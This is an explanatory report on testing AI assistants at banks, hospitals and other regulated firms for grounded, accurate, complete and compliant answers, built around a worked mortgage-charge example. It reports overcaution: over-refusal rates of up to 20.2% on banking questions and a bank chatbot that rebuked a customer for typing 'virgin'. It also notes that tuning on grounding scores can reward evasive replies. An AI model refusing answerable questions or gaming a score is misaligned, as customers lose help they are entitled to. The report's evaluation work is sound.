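# Testing Whether AI Assistants in Regulated Industries Give Grounded, Accurate and Compliant Answers

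## How a regulated firm's assistant answers a question and where it can fail

Banks, insurers, hospitals, law firms and drug companies use AI assistants to answer questions from customers and staff in ordinary language. Each assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fluent prose. The model holds no reliable record of details such as one bank's current charges, so the firm adds other parts: written instructions, a search over approved documents, filters on inputs and outputs, and a chat window. In this report, "assistant" means the model and these parts together. A "source document" is any text the firm has approved as a basis for answers, such as a policy, price list, drug label or statute.

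Firms test these assistants because a fluent wrong answer looks just like a right one and can cost a customer money, harm a patient or put the firm in breach of the law. Testers check whether answers are grounded (the source documents support them), accurate (they are true), complete (they do not mislead by omission) and compliant (they follow the rules on what the firm may tell people). The cause of a bad answer is often outside the language model, so it helps to follow a single question through the whole system.

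### A question about a mortgage

Take an invented British bank with a mortgage assistant. Under the bank's price list, early repayment costs 2% of the amount repaid in years 1 and 2, 1% in year 3 and nothing afterwards, and each year the customer may repay 10% of the balance free. A customer in year 2 who owes £200,000 asks what it will cost to repay £30,000. The free allowance is £20,000, so the charge falls on the remaining £10,000:

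2% × (£30,000 − 10% × £200,000) = 2% × £10,000 = £200

Real lenders have similar rules. The UK lender Halifax gives an example on its customer page *Early repayment charges*, in which a borrower who owes £50,000 and overpays by £8,000 pays 5% of the £3,000 above the allowance, which is £150. The page also lists conditions that a short answer could omit. The allowance is 10% of the balance on 1 January, whatever the balance is on the day the customer asks. Halifax can change the allowance on three months' notice. A borrower who overpays and then clears the whole mortgage within six months pays a charge based on the balance six months earlier. If the invented bank also used the January balance, and the customer owed £210,000 then, the right answer would be £180.

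### From the documents to the reply

The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of the ways RAG fails, based on three systems in research, education and biomedicine. It divides the process into two stages. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into short passages, turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), and stores both. When a question comes in, software turns it into an embedding too and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it.

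Gaps or errors in the document collection can cause failures before anyone asks a question. The collection may lack the needed document. The assistant should then say it doesn't know, but Barnett and colleagues warn that it may answer anyway if the question is close to the documents' subject. The document may also be out of date. If last year's price list, with a rate of 3%, is still in the collection, the assistant may answer £300 and cite a genuine bank document.

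Splitting documents into passages can also separate facts that belong together, such as the percentages and the 10% allowance. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) measured this problem in an assistant for technical support staff at a Romanian government agency, which answers largely from old support tickets. The search matches the description of the problem, but in 73% of the 1,362 tickets with a usable database script, the script was in a different passage from that description. Mușetoiu therefore gave the model the whole ticket whenever the search found any part of it. On 27 tickets, the share of key technical names from the real solution that appeared in the answer rose from 46% to 83%.

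The assistant then searches for relevant passages, but customers rarely use the bank's own vocabulary. They might write "pay off a chunk" where the price list has "early repayment charge". *Evidence-Gated Bilingual RAG for Reliable Consumer Banking Search* (Rayyan, Abdelmonem and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on the public web pages of the National Bank of Egypt, and gives the example of someone who wants "a card for travel". The system runs two searches, one mainly by meaning and one by shared words, and takes up to 50 passages from each. It merges the lists by giving each passage 1/(60 + its rank) points for each list it appears in. A second model then reorders up to 20 of the highest-scoring passages and keeps five. With a conventional version of this search, the expected page came first for 50.5% of 210 queries. After the researchers added steps that identify the type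 of request and favour pages of that type, the figure was 79.1%, but the expected page was still missing from the top five for almost a fifth of the queries. All 210 queries were paraphrases of 22 questions that had helped to shape the system's rules, so the search would probably do worse on new customers' questions.

The software now assembles the text that the model will read: the firm's instructions, the passages and the customer's question. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) prints the instructions for an assistant that more than 40 financial institutions use. The model must answer only from the numbered sources, cite each source it uses, and reply "I don't know" if none is relevant. Such instructions work only if they reach the model. In the Romanian system, the software that ran the model had a default limit of roughly 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and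 the rules alone took up about 2,000. When the rules and passages together exceeded the limit, the software silently cut off the beginning, which held the rules and the best-matching documents. Answers then broke the rules, once including the rule about which language to use, and Mușetoiu at first blamed a weak model.

The model then drafts an answer, and it can make mistakes even when it has every passage it needs. It may apply the year 3 rate and arrive at £100, or invent an administration fee. Rayyan and colleagues ran 26 questions through their whole system. The search found the expected page in all 17 cases where they had recorded one. The system wrote 22 answers, of which an automated check rated 16 as supported by the retrieved text, five as partly supported and one as unsupported. Only 18 of the 26 cases passed on every count. The sample is tiny, and the same model wrote and checked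 the answers, but the results show that finding the right page does not guarantee a good answer.

### Filters, refusals and the hand-over to a person

A guardrail is a limit on what the assistant may say or do, set by law, a regulator or the firm. A filter is software that enforces a guardrail by blocking or changing a question or an answer. Before the Egyptian system drafts an answer, a gate sorts the query into three outcomes, "Answer", "Related Mismatch" (the best passage belongs to the wrong kind of product) or "No Answer". After drafting, another check compares the draft's factual claims with the passages. If the passages don't support the draft, the system makes one stricter rewrite. If that also fails, the customer gets no answer.

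A draft can be a problem even when every fact in it is right. Suppose the mortgage assistant gives the £200 figure and adds that the customer should repay now rather than wait for year 3. That is a personal recommendation, which the bank may not be allowed to give through a chat window. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats advice outside an assistant's declared purpose as a failure, even if it is technically correct.

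Filters can also flag harmless messages. *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word 'virgin'* (Hogg, 2025) reports that in January 2025 a customer asked the bank Virgin Money whether he could merge two of its savings accounts. The chatbot rebuked him for his language and threatened to end the chat, apparently because of the word "virgin". The bank removed the chatbot, an older one with basic language processing. The bank's newer assistant, Redi, did not repeat the mistake and can pass a customer to a human agent when it cannot answer.

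The rebuke was a false alarm, which means that a check flagged something that was fine. A missed error is a fault that a check lets through. Both terms apply to filters and to tests. If the reference answer is "£200", a grader that fails "two hundred pounds" because the wording differs raises a false alarm, and one that passes "£600" misses an error. Making a check stricter usually reduces missed errors but increases false alarms.

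Refusals involve the same trade-off. An assistant abstains when it declines to answer or passes the question to a person, and abstaining when the documents do support an answer is called over-refusal. Katerenchuk and colleagues tested three models on 258 banking questions, some deliberately unanswerable. Google's Gemma 3, untuned, replied "I don't know" 4.3% of the time, their own tuned version 12.0% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 20.2%. They regard the first rate as unsafe and the last as excessive, but the rates alone can't establish that because it depends on which questions each model declined.

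### Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Suppose the customer gets the answer £600, which is 2% of the full £30,000. This answer leaves out the allowance, but the figure alone doesn't show where the error occurred.

| Where the passage about the allowance was | What failed | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| In none of the approved documents | Document collection | The missing page |
| In the documents, but not among the passages found | Search | Cutting-up, search or ranking |
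| Found, but cut off before it reached the model | Assembly of the text | Length limits and the order of the text |
| In front of the model | Drafting | The model or its instructions |

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates much of this diagnosis for the helpdesk assistant of a US supercomputing centre. The centre is not a regulated firm, but its assistant has the same architecture. For each answer, the software checks whether the retrieved passages were enough to answer the question and whether the necessary information existed anywhere in the collection. If the passages fell short but the collection contained the information, the search was at fault. If the collection lacked the information, someone has to write the missing document. The software attributes an error to the model only when the passages were sufficient.

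Checking retrieval first matters because an answer written from poor passages will usually look like a drafting failure too. *RECTIFY* (2026), a workbench for repairing RAG systems, also checks retrieval before grounding. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds the failure in the table's third row, which it calls "packing failure". It separates this from search and drafting failures because a single accuracy score would not show which team needs to fix the problem.

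Over 2,174 live answers, Jiang and colleagues cut the share that their software could not diagnose from 41.4% to 14.2%, mostly by getting a verdict on retrieval for answers that had lacked one. The software can still be wrong, and its diagnoses matched those of human experts on 40 of the 52 answers that the researchers had kept out of the tuning.

### Test questions, benchmarks and live answers

To find such faults before customers do, a firm needs test questions, each with a reference answer that a competent person has written or approved. For the mortgage question, the reference answer is £200, with the reasoning. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes how the telecoms company Orange made such a set. Employees read pages of at most 1,000 words from 479 business documents, wrote questions about them, answered the questions and marked the words that contained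 each answer. They produced 96 questions, including 15 that the documents did not answer, for which the correct response was "I don't know".

The marked words let evaluators score the search separately from the answer. Brabant measures the percentage of them that appear in the five passages the search returns. A cruder method gives credit for any passage from the right document, so a search could score well by finding the bank's price list even if it missed the line about the allowance. In Orange's data, the cruder score had almost no correlation with human ratings of the answers (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement), while the marked-word score had a correlation of 0.35.

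Katerenchuk and colleagues compared models on FinanceBench, a public set of 150 questions about US company filings. Their tuned model scored highest at 0.284, followed by the untuned Gemma 3 (0.249) and GPT-4.1 (0.238). On their own 258 questions from three financial institutions, the untuned model led with 0.964, followed by the tuned one (0.936) and GPT-4.1 (0.900). Both scores are called F1 but may be calculated differently, so they can't be compared across the two sets. The change in order is still a reason not to choose a bank's model from a public ranking. Each banking question came with five passages already chosen, so the test could not show some failures possible in a deployed assistant, such as a failed search or a cut-off instruction.

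*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the AI Verify Foundation's report on a Singaporean pilot that began in 2025, argues for testing the whole application. A hospital tolerates far less made-up information than an internal helpdesk, and each data source or process that a firm connects to the model adds another place where the application can fail. The pilot therefore accepted only applications that were live or about to go live.

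Tests before release can compare the assistant's answers with reference answers, and Zhou proposes using the results to decide whether to release a new version. But these tests cover only the questions someone thought to include. Replaying two incidents from the agency's live queue exposed three defects that Mușetoiu's 21 curated questions had missed, including the silent cut-off, which had gone on for weeks.

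Live questions come from real customers but have no reference answers, so a firm has to rely on indirect signs that an answer was right or pay experts to read a sample. Jiang and colleagues diagnosed 2,174 answers, of which 150 had an expert's label. In Katerenchuk and colleagues' comparison of 3,297 live queries at a large US credit union, the share resolved rose from 77.4% with the previous model to 84.5% with theirs. But a query could well count as resolved even if the customer accepted a wrong answer, such as one that misquoted a charge as £600.

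### What regulation adds

For a bank, that £600 may be a breach of a legal duty as well as a service problem. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no extra rules for AI and applies its existing ones, including the duty to communicate in a way that meets customers' information needs. Some of these rules are specific enough to test against. The FCA's *Early repayment charges* (2019) requires a lender to be able to express such a charge as a cash value, so an assistant asked about the cost should answer in pounds. The FCA's *MCOB 7A.3 Early repayment disclosure* applies when a borrower gives notice of wanting to pay off a mortgage early, and requires the lender to quantify the implications and set out its assumptions without delay. A customer who merely asks about repaying £30,000 may not have triggered that duty. A careful bank might still hold its assistant to that standard, in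 which case a bare "£200" would fall short because it doesn't include which day's balance the sum assumes.

Regulated firms must also keep evidence because a supervisor may ask for it. One FCA rule, which exempts "common platform firms", requires orderly records sufficient for the regulator to monitor compliance, particularly with obligations to clients. Zhou recommends that an assistant's logs capture the prompt, model version and output in enough detail to investigate an incident, while masking sensitive data. To explain a £600 answer months later, the mortgage bank would also need the passages the search returned that day and the version of the price list they came from.

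## Grounded, accurate and complete answers

A customer who hears that the charge is "£200, which is 2% of the £10,000 above your free allowance" has had an answer that is grounded, accurate and complete. Because these properties often occur together, testers can easily take a test of one for a test of all three. Their exact definitions are:

- Grounded: the source documents supplied to the model support every claim in the answer. A claim is one statement that a tester can check on its own.
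- Accurate: every claim in the answer is true, whatever the documents say.
- Complete: the answer leaves out nothing the user needs in order not to be misled.

Groundedness and accuracy depend on the claims an answer makes, while completeness depends on whether it includes the facts it should. Deleting a sentence can make an answer incomplete, but it can't make the answer ungrounded or inaccurate unless that sentence qualified another one. An empty answer is perfectly grounded and accurate, so a team that tunes its assistant on grounding scores alone will reward short, evasive replies unless it first rejects any answer that doesn't meet the customer's request.

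Five possible replies to the mortgage customer show that no property guarantees another.

| Reply to "What will it cost to repay £30,000?" | Grounded | Accurate | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200, which is 2% of the £10,000 above your free allowance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| £300, which is 3% of the £10,000 above your free allowance (the model received last year's price list) | Yes | No | No |
| The rate in year 2 is 2% | Yes | Yes | No |
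| £200, with the reasoning, plus a true remark about the Bank of England that no document contains | No | Yes | Yes |
| £200, with the reasoning, plus an invented £50 administration fee | No | No | Yes |

The £300 reply is incomplete because it omits the current rate. The reply with the invented fee counts as complete because completeness covers only what an answer leaves out, and this reply misleads by adding something.

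### What counts as support

The definition of "grounded" depends on what "support" means. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) try to define this precisely in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies passages with it and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to these passages, [statement]". The reader judges the statement as of a particular time and with a chosen level of confidence.

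Before applying the test, the reader has to restate the reply so that it makes sense on its own. In the researchers' example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies that he was 25. The reader restates this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." The source paragraph gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age. The statement still passes because a reader can work out his age from the two dates.

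In their trials, Rashkin and colleagues asked five people to judge each output. The judges first decided whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, then compared it with the source. An output failed if any part of it was not supported by the source. The judges did not assess whether the output was true, and the researchers leave the quality of the source to other measures.

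The large cloud companies sell or publish automated versions of this test, and differences in their definitions change the results. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* requires the supplied texts to entail the whole claim, and treats each sentence as one claim. The sentence "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" fails because of the date, although the names are right. The service returns a score from 0 to 1 that roughly equals the fraction of claims with support, so an answer with nine supported sentences and one invented charge would score about 0.9. Google Cloud also describes the score as a sign of "overall accuracy", but this holds only if the supplied texts are true.

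Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a filter that scores answers separately for grounding in the source and relevance to the question, and blocks those with low scores. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* defines any information that isn't in the source as ungrounded. If the source gives the capitals of Britain and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant. For tests before release, AWS's *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* lists separate scores for correctness, completeness and faithfulness, AWS's term for staying within the retrieved texts.

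Microsoft's approach is less consistent. Its *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators (classic)* defines groundedness as the "precision" side of an answer, meaning that the answer contains nothing from outside the supplied texts, and response completeness as the "recall" side, meaning that nothing critical in an expected answer is missing. Each gets a score from 1 to 5 and passes at 3 unless the firm changes the threshold. But the instructions in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, a file in Microsoft's evaluation library for .NET, combine the two in one score. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) must give 2 for contradicting the source, 3 for adding unsupported details and 4 for leaving out critical ones. When the judge also has the user's question, it must give 3 to an answer with incorrect information and 4 to a correct but incomplete one.

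A bank therefore can't compare one supplier's "groundedness" score with another's. Even within one product, it needs to read the scale before choosing a pass mark. On the .NET scale, a pass mark of 4 would let through an answer that leaves out the free allowance.

### Five hard cases

Suppose the assistant quotes a 3% charge from last year's price list and tells the customer £300. The answer is inaccurate, but whether it is grounded depends on whether the passage shows its date. If the passage is undated, a reader will agree that the charge is 3% according to the price list. If it includes the words "valid until 31 December", a careful reader will agree only that the charge was 3% last year, so the passage doesn't support the claim about today's charge. Dating every passage, including those that software has cut from the middle of a document, can therefore turn an accuracy failure into a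 grounding failure, which is easier for software to catch. Google's service accepts labels for each text, such as author and title, and a bank could use them to record the dates between which a price list applied.

An answer can also be accurate but ungrounded. If the assistant adds from memory that the Bank of England sets Bank Rate, the remark is true but has no support in the source, and AWS's rule about new information makes no exception for true information. A grounding check cannot distinguish this remark from an invented fee. Some outside knowledge is unavoidable, however. Rashkin and colleagues point out that a reader needs to know which three films make up *The Lord of the Rings* before agreeing to a claim about the trilogy's length. Google's service also exempts sentences such as "Here is what I found", which state no fact that needs support. A firm has to decide how far such exemptions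 extend. For instance, it might let the assistant rely on memory for the number of days in a month but not for tax rules.

Approved documents can also conflict. For example, the bank's price list might set the free allowance at 10% of the current balance, while its mortgage terms set it at 10% of the balance on 1 January. If the customer owed £210,000 in January, the charge is £200 under the price list and £180 under the mortgage terms. Either figure passes the "according to" test if the assistant presents only the document that supports it. Google's wording requires support from "one or more" of the supplied texts, so £200 would pass even if the mortgage terms were also supplied. AWS evaluates all the supplied sources together but gives no rule for sources that disagree. The bank will charge only one amount, so at least one of the answers is inaccurate. Until someone corrects the documents,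 the bank needs its own rule, for example that mortgage terms override price lists, or that the assistant passes the question to a person when documents conflict.

The £200 is a hard case because the figure appears in no document. The rate and the allowance come from the price list, and the balance and the repayment come from the customer. The full claim is that someone in year 2 who owes £200,000 and repays £30,000 will pay £200. This follows from the price list by arithmetic, so it should pass Rashkin and colleagues' test. It may score lower on AWS's "Classic" setting, which marks down even reasonable inferences and applies unless the firm selects the newer "Standard" setting. A strict filter could then block the correct £200 but allow the bare statement that the rate is 2%, which is less useful and more likely to mislead. If the assistant shows its working, a tester can check each input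 and software can repeat the calculation. The working also exposes assumptions. The charge is £200 only if the bank uses today's balance, just as the three *Lord of the Rings* films total 558 minutes (178 + 179 + 201) only in their cinema versions.

Finally, suppose the assistant replies, "In year 2 the rate is 2%. It falls to 1% in year 3 and to nothing after that." Both sentences are true, and the price list supports both. The customer multiplies £30,000 by 2%, expects to pay £600 and decides not to repay. Under Google's definition, this answer is fully grounded. Rashkin and colleagues told their judges to fail an output that misrepresents the source by leaving out important context, so they could fail this one. On the .NET scale, it would probably lose one point.

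Keeping omissions out of the grounding score, as this report's definitions do, is more useful because the bank has to remove an unsupported claim but add a missing allowance. The bank can't tell from a combined score of 4 out of 5 which repair to make, and such a score makes a threefold error in the customer's expectations look small.

### Is grounding in approved documents enough?

Many assistants have instructions to answer only from approved documents, and a firm might reasonably hope that an answer which obeys them needs no further test. The argument has four premises:

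1. The approved documents are true and current.
2. The search found the passages that the question needs.
3. Every claim in the answer follows from those passages.
4. The supported claims, taken together, do not mislead.

If all four premises hold, the answer is accurate and complete. Accuracy requires only that the documents are true and the claims follow from them, since whatever follows from true statements is true. Completeness requires the premises about the search and about misleading the customer. Each premise can fail, and each kind of failure needs its own test.

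Documents contain mistakes, go out of date and contradict one another. A grounding test cannot reveal these problems because it checks answers against those same documents. The bank needs a standard from outside the collection, such as reference answers that a mortgage specialist works out from the system that bills customers. Testers can also put both last year's and the current price list in a test copy of the collection and see which the assistant uses. Some errors will still go undetected, because the specialist may have learned the rules from the same faulty documents.

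The search may miss a passage, as the Egyptian banking system's search sometimes did. If the model never receives the passage about the allowance, an answer that omits the allowance can still get a perfect grounding score, because the grader checks the answer only against what the search returned. To detect the missing passage, testers have to compare the retrieved passages with a reference answer. AWS's "context coverage" score measures how much of the information in the reference answer appears in the retrieved texts. Microsoft's guidance also diagnoses the fault from the model's answer. If the model made full use of its passages and the answer is still incomplete, the passages did not fully address the question.

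A passage can contain every number in a claim and still not support the claim. AWS gives the example of a bank whose documents set a 23.99% charge for late credit-card payments. An assistant that calls 23.99% the card's "transaction charge" has copied the figure correctly but misstated what it is for. A search for matching numbers would miss this error, so the test has to compare the full claim with the passage.

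An assistant may also give the right figure without using the document. Such an answer is grounded by the definition, which requires only that the documents support the claim, but the assistant may not stay grounded when the documents change. Testers can check for this by changing the rate in a test copy of the price list from 2% to 2.7%. An assistant that still answers 2% is not relying on the document and will probably keep giving the old rate after the next real price change.

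The premise about misleading the customer is the hardest to test by checking single claims. Each sentence of the reply about rates passes, but a customer could still wrongly conclude that repaying £30,000 will cost £600, although no sentence says so. Testers therefore need a list of points the answer must include. An expert writes each point, called a correctness criterion, for one specific question. For the mortgage question, the criteria might be the rate, the free allowance, the resulting charge and the balance used in the calculation. Testers can also show the answer to people who don't know the rules and ask them what they would expect to pay.

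Commercial completeness scores only approximate this. AWS's RAG tests measure whether an answer resolves all aspects of the question, but a customer who has never heard of the allowance won't ask about it. AWS's *Use metrics to understand model performance* describes a completeness judge for tests of models, which also considers a reference answer if the firm supplies one. Microsoft's score always requires an expected answer. The AWS judge and Microsoft's score can reliably detect a missing allowance only if the person who wrote the reference answer included it.

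Defenders of grounding reasonably reply that a firm can control its documents but not the facts they describe. It can give each document an owner and an expiry date, withdraw old versions and record who approved each change. When an answer turns out to be wrong, correcting the page also corrects every later answer that relies on it. The firm can also check grounding while the customer waits. Google designed its grounding-check service to respond in under half a second so that a chatbot can check every reply. An accuracy test usually needs a reference answer, which exists for test questions but not for new customer questions. Rashkin and colleagues similarly separate grounding from source quality, taking the source as given and leaving the system's designers to choose trustworthy sources.

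How well this reply works depends on the kind of document. A bank sets its charges by publishing its price list. The current list can still be wrong for a particular customer, whose mortgage offer may fix different terms, but the bank has the authority and the records to settle the matter. A hospital's guideline on drug interactions and an adviser's note on tax allowances, however, report facts that the hospital and the adviser don't control. Approving these documents doesn't make them true, and they can become false without anyone editing them.

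Controlling the documents also does little to ensure that the search finds the right passage or that the model mentions the allowance. A firm can reduce both risks by rewriting its documents, for example by stating the rate and the allowance in the same sentence so that software is unlikely to separate them. But it has to test for completeness to find out whether the rewrite worked. It is therefore sensible to require that an answer be grounded before a customer sees it, but grounding should not be the only criterion for releasing the assistant.

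### Invented and omitted content in medicine

Medical summaries are useful for measuring the properties separately because the patient's record is a fixed source. A summary can include something the record does not support, or leave out something a doctor needs. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) compared handoff notes written by a language model with those written by physicians, on scales from 1 to 5. Handoff notes pass a patient's details from the emergency department to the next team.

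| Average rating | Language model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

None of the 150 correctness ratings for the model's notes was below 3, but 8% of the completeness ratings were 2, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes. A hospital that checked only for false statements would have overrated the model's notes. However, the model trailed the physicians by more on correctness than on completeness, because the physicians left things out too. Which weakness looks more serious depends on whether the hospital compares the model's notes with ideal notes or with the notes it already has. The models of 2024 are now old, so the ratings are poor evidence of how well current ones perform.

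*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* measured hallucination (invented content) and omission in recommendations for treating acute ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. A language model on its own had average rates of 33.6% for hallucination and 38.5% for omission. A framework in which several model-based agents shared the task reduced these to 20.6% and 24.5%. Omissions were more common in both set-ups, and a test for invented content alone would have missed them. The two rates fell by similar amounts, so the faults may share a cause, such as errors in interpreting the case.

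Neither rate measures how much harm the errors could do. An invented middle name and an invented allergy each count as one unsupported claim, but a hospital would want a much lower limit for invented allergies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues in which only one of 30 studies analysed the risk to patients. Reported hallucination rates in this field range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Differences in tasks and in what researchers counted probably explain much of this range, so a hospital can't use a published rate to estimate how often its own assistant will hallucinate.

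### Wrong and incomplete answers about money

The largest recent test in finance, Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), used one score for accuracy and completeness. Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, put 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, debt and savings to 18 popular models. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn reports that the models made mistakes 57% of the time on average. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, adds that Saturn ran each question five times and left one retired model out of the headline figure.

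All-or-nothing marking is defensible, because a customer who misses a deadline gets little comfort from the correct figures around it. But it makes the score depend heavily on how many points the examiners require. Suppose a model supplies each required point 90% of the time, independently of the others. On a question with eight required points it would pass

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

of the time. By coincidence that is the average pass rate Saturn found, though the calculation is only an illustration and the real number of points per question may have been quite different. The same effect may explain part of the gap between easy questions, where 54% of answers passed, and hard ones, where 12% did. The hard questions had several parts, with tax rules that interact, and so presumably more points to miss. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that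 some models failed 99% of the hard questions. The best model overall, Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of all answers and 33% of those to hard questions.

Saturn's breakdown of the failures is more informative than the headline. The percentages in the middle column come from Randall, and the right column shows them multiplied by the 57% failure rate.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
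|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Required figure, limit or deadline missing | 18.4% | 10% |
| Fabricated rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Out-of-date guidance | 2.3% | 1% |

Omissions therefore made up at least 55.5% of the failures, or roughly 32% of all answers. If those answers were otherwise correct, about a quarter of all answers failed for some other reason, and the claim that chatbots are "wrong" most of the time counts incomplete answers as incorrect ones. Omissions still matter, because a customer can lose as much money when an answer leaves out a deadline as when it gives a false one.

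A bank with its own assistant needs to interpret these results carefully. Saturn sells a product that competes with general chatbots for advisers' trust, so it has an interest in showing that the chatbots do badly. It also tested general models rather than assistants that answer from a firm's documents, so the study did not measure grounding. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found the same two faults in its test of general AI tools. The tools got the annual limit on tax-free savings accounts (ISAs) wrong and often did not allow for rules that can differ between the regions of the UK.

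The breakdown suggests that current, approved documents would help most by reducing fabricated rules and out-of-date guidance, but those made up only 8.4% of Saturn's failures. The documents may also reduce omissions by giving the model the missing figure, though the model still has to include it in its answer. A bank could measure the effect by running its own questions with and without the documents and recording whether each failed answer contained an unsupported claim, contained a false claim or omitted a necessary fact.

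## Checking each claim against the source document

An answer can mix correct and incorrect statements, and a single score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Many grounding tests therefore split the answer into claims and check each one against the source documents. The method became well known through *FActScore*, which Min and colleagues published in 2023. They had language models write biographies, broke each biography into short facts and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. A bank can check its assistant's answers against its price list in the same way.

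### The procedure

Suppose the mortgage assistant tells the customer, "In year 2 the early repayment charge is 2%, and it falls to 1% in year 3. You can repay 10% of your balance free each year. Your charge is £600. We will process your payment within five working days." A tester, or software, checks this reply in five steps.

1. Split the answer into claims. The first sentence contains two, so the four sentences yield five claims.
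2. Rewrite each claim so that it stands alone. "Your charge is £600" becomes "A customer in year 2 who owes £200,000 and repays £30,000 will pay a charge of £600."
3. Find the passages that bear on the claim. For the £600, these are the line with the rate and the line with the free allowance.
4. Label the claim. It is supported if the passages imply it, contradicted if they conflict with it, and unsupported if they do neither.
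5. Combine the labels into a score.

| Claim | What the price list contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The charge in year 2 is 2% | The same rate | Supported |
| The charge in year 3 is 1% | The same rate | Supported |
| The customer can repay 10% free each year | The same allowance | Supported |
| This customer's charge is £600 | 2% × (£30,000 − £20,000) = £200 | Contradicted |
| The bank processes payments within five working days | Nothing | Unsupported |

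The usual score is the support rate:

support rate = supported claims ÷ all claims = 3 ÷ 5 = 60%

The incorrect £600 charge harms the customer, but it lowers the support rate no more than any other error. The support rate would still be 60% if the assistant had given the right charge and the wrong interest rate for year 3, an error that makes no difference to someone repaying now. A bank should therefore decide before the test which kinds of claim are serious enough for one error to fail the answer. Amounts, deadlines and eligibility conditions are obvious candidates.

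It also helps to count contradicted and unsupported claims separately. A contradicted claim suggests that the model misread a passage or got a sum wrong. An unsupported one may come from the model's memory, or the search may have missed the page that supports it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks and repairs answers about US company filings and labels the two kinds of claim separately. When the system finds no evidence for a claim, it searches again. It does not count such claims as supported by default, because a lack of evidence is not the same as agreement with the evidence.

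### Scores for claims and scores for answers

A firm can also count answers instead of claims:

share of fully supported answers = answers in which every claim is supported ÷ all answers

This score is much lower than the support rate whenever answers contain several claims. Suppose 2% of an assistant's claims lack support, each answer has five claims, and the errors are independent of one another. The share of answers with at least one such claim is

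1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

or about one answer in ten. With 20 claims per answer it would be 33%. Five is a realistic number, since Guo and colleagues' test set has 4,847 claims in 1,200 answers, or about four each.

Errors are rarely independent, because one missing passage can leave several claims in the same answer unsupported. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 5,000 claims, of which 100 lack support. If each unsupported claim is in a different answer, 100 answers are affected, but if they come in groups of five, only 20 are. A firm therefore has to measure both the share of claims that lack support and the share of answers affected, because it can't work out one from the other.

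Suppliers can also choose whether to report the share of claims that are supported or the share of answers that are fully supported. If 70% of answers are fully supported and each has ten independent claims, about 96.5% of the claims are supported. A supplier could describe that system as having "over 96% of statements supported" or say that "30% of answers contain an unsupported statement". The answer score is closer to what a customer experiences, but like any grounding score, it needs to be used with a completeness test.

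Some graders convert the support rate into a mark, which hides more detail. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (Caillaut, Qader and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of language models for finance, using an LLM judge that was given one long instruction. The judge had to split each answer into claims of at most 120 characters, label them, quote evidence, calculate the support rate and convert it to a mark from 1 to 5.

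| Support rate | Mark |
|---|---|
| Over 90% | 5 |
| Over 75%, up to 90% | 4 |
| Over 50%, up to 75% | 3 |
| Over 30%, up to 50% | 2 |
| 30% or less | 1 |

The five-claim mortgage answer gets a 3. If the assistant gave the same unsupported £600 figure in a longer reply with 19 supported claims, the support rate would be 95% and the mark would be 5, but the customer would still expect to pay £600. An answer with nine supported claims out of ten gets a 4, because a 5 requires more than 90%. Adding one more supported claim raises the rate to 90.9% and the mark to 5. If a bank applied these bands to its average support rate, a system just above 90% would get the top mark even though about 41% of its five-claim answers contained an error.

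Caillaut and colleagues avoid the banding problem by publishing the rates themselves, but their published "faithfulness" score counts ambiguous claims as supported. If a judge called the promise about five working days ambiguous, the mortgage answer would score 80% on that formula and 60% on the formula in the judge's instructions.

### How splitting changes the score

The number of claims in an answer depends on the person or tool that splits it into claims. The same mortgage reply can therefore get at least four different support rates, even when evaluators agree on the facts.

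| How the answer is split | Supported | Support rate |
|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Five claims, as above | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Seven claims, adding "the customer is in year 2" and "the bank charges for early repayment" | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Five claims, but the software loses the £600 | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Google Cloud's grounding service treats each sentence as one claim. Splitting sentences into smaller claims tends to raise the score of an answer like this one, because correct sentences often break into several obvious facts while the wrong figure remains one claim. The answer score varies less with how the reply is split, and this reply fails it under all four splits.

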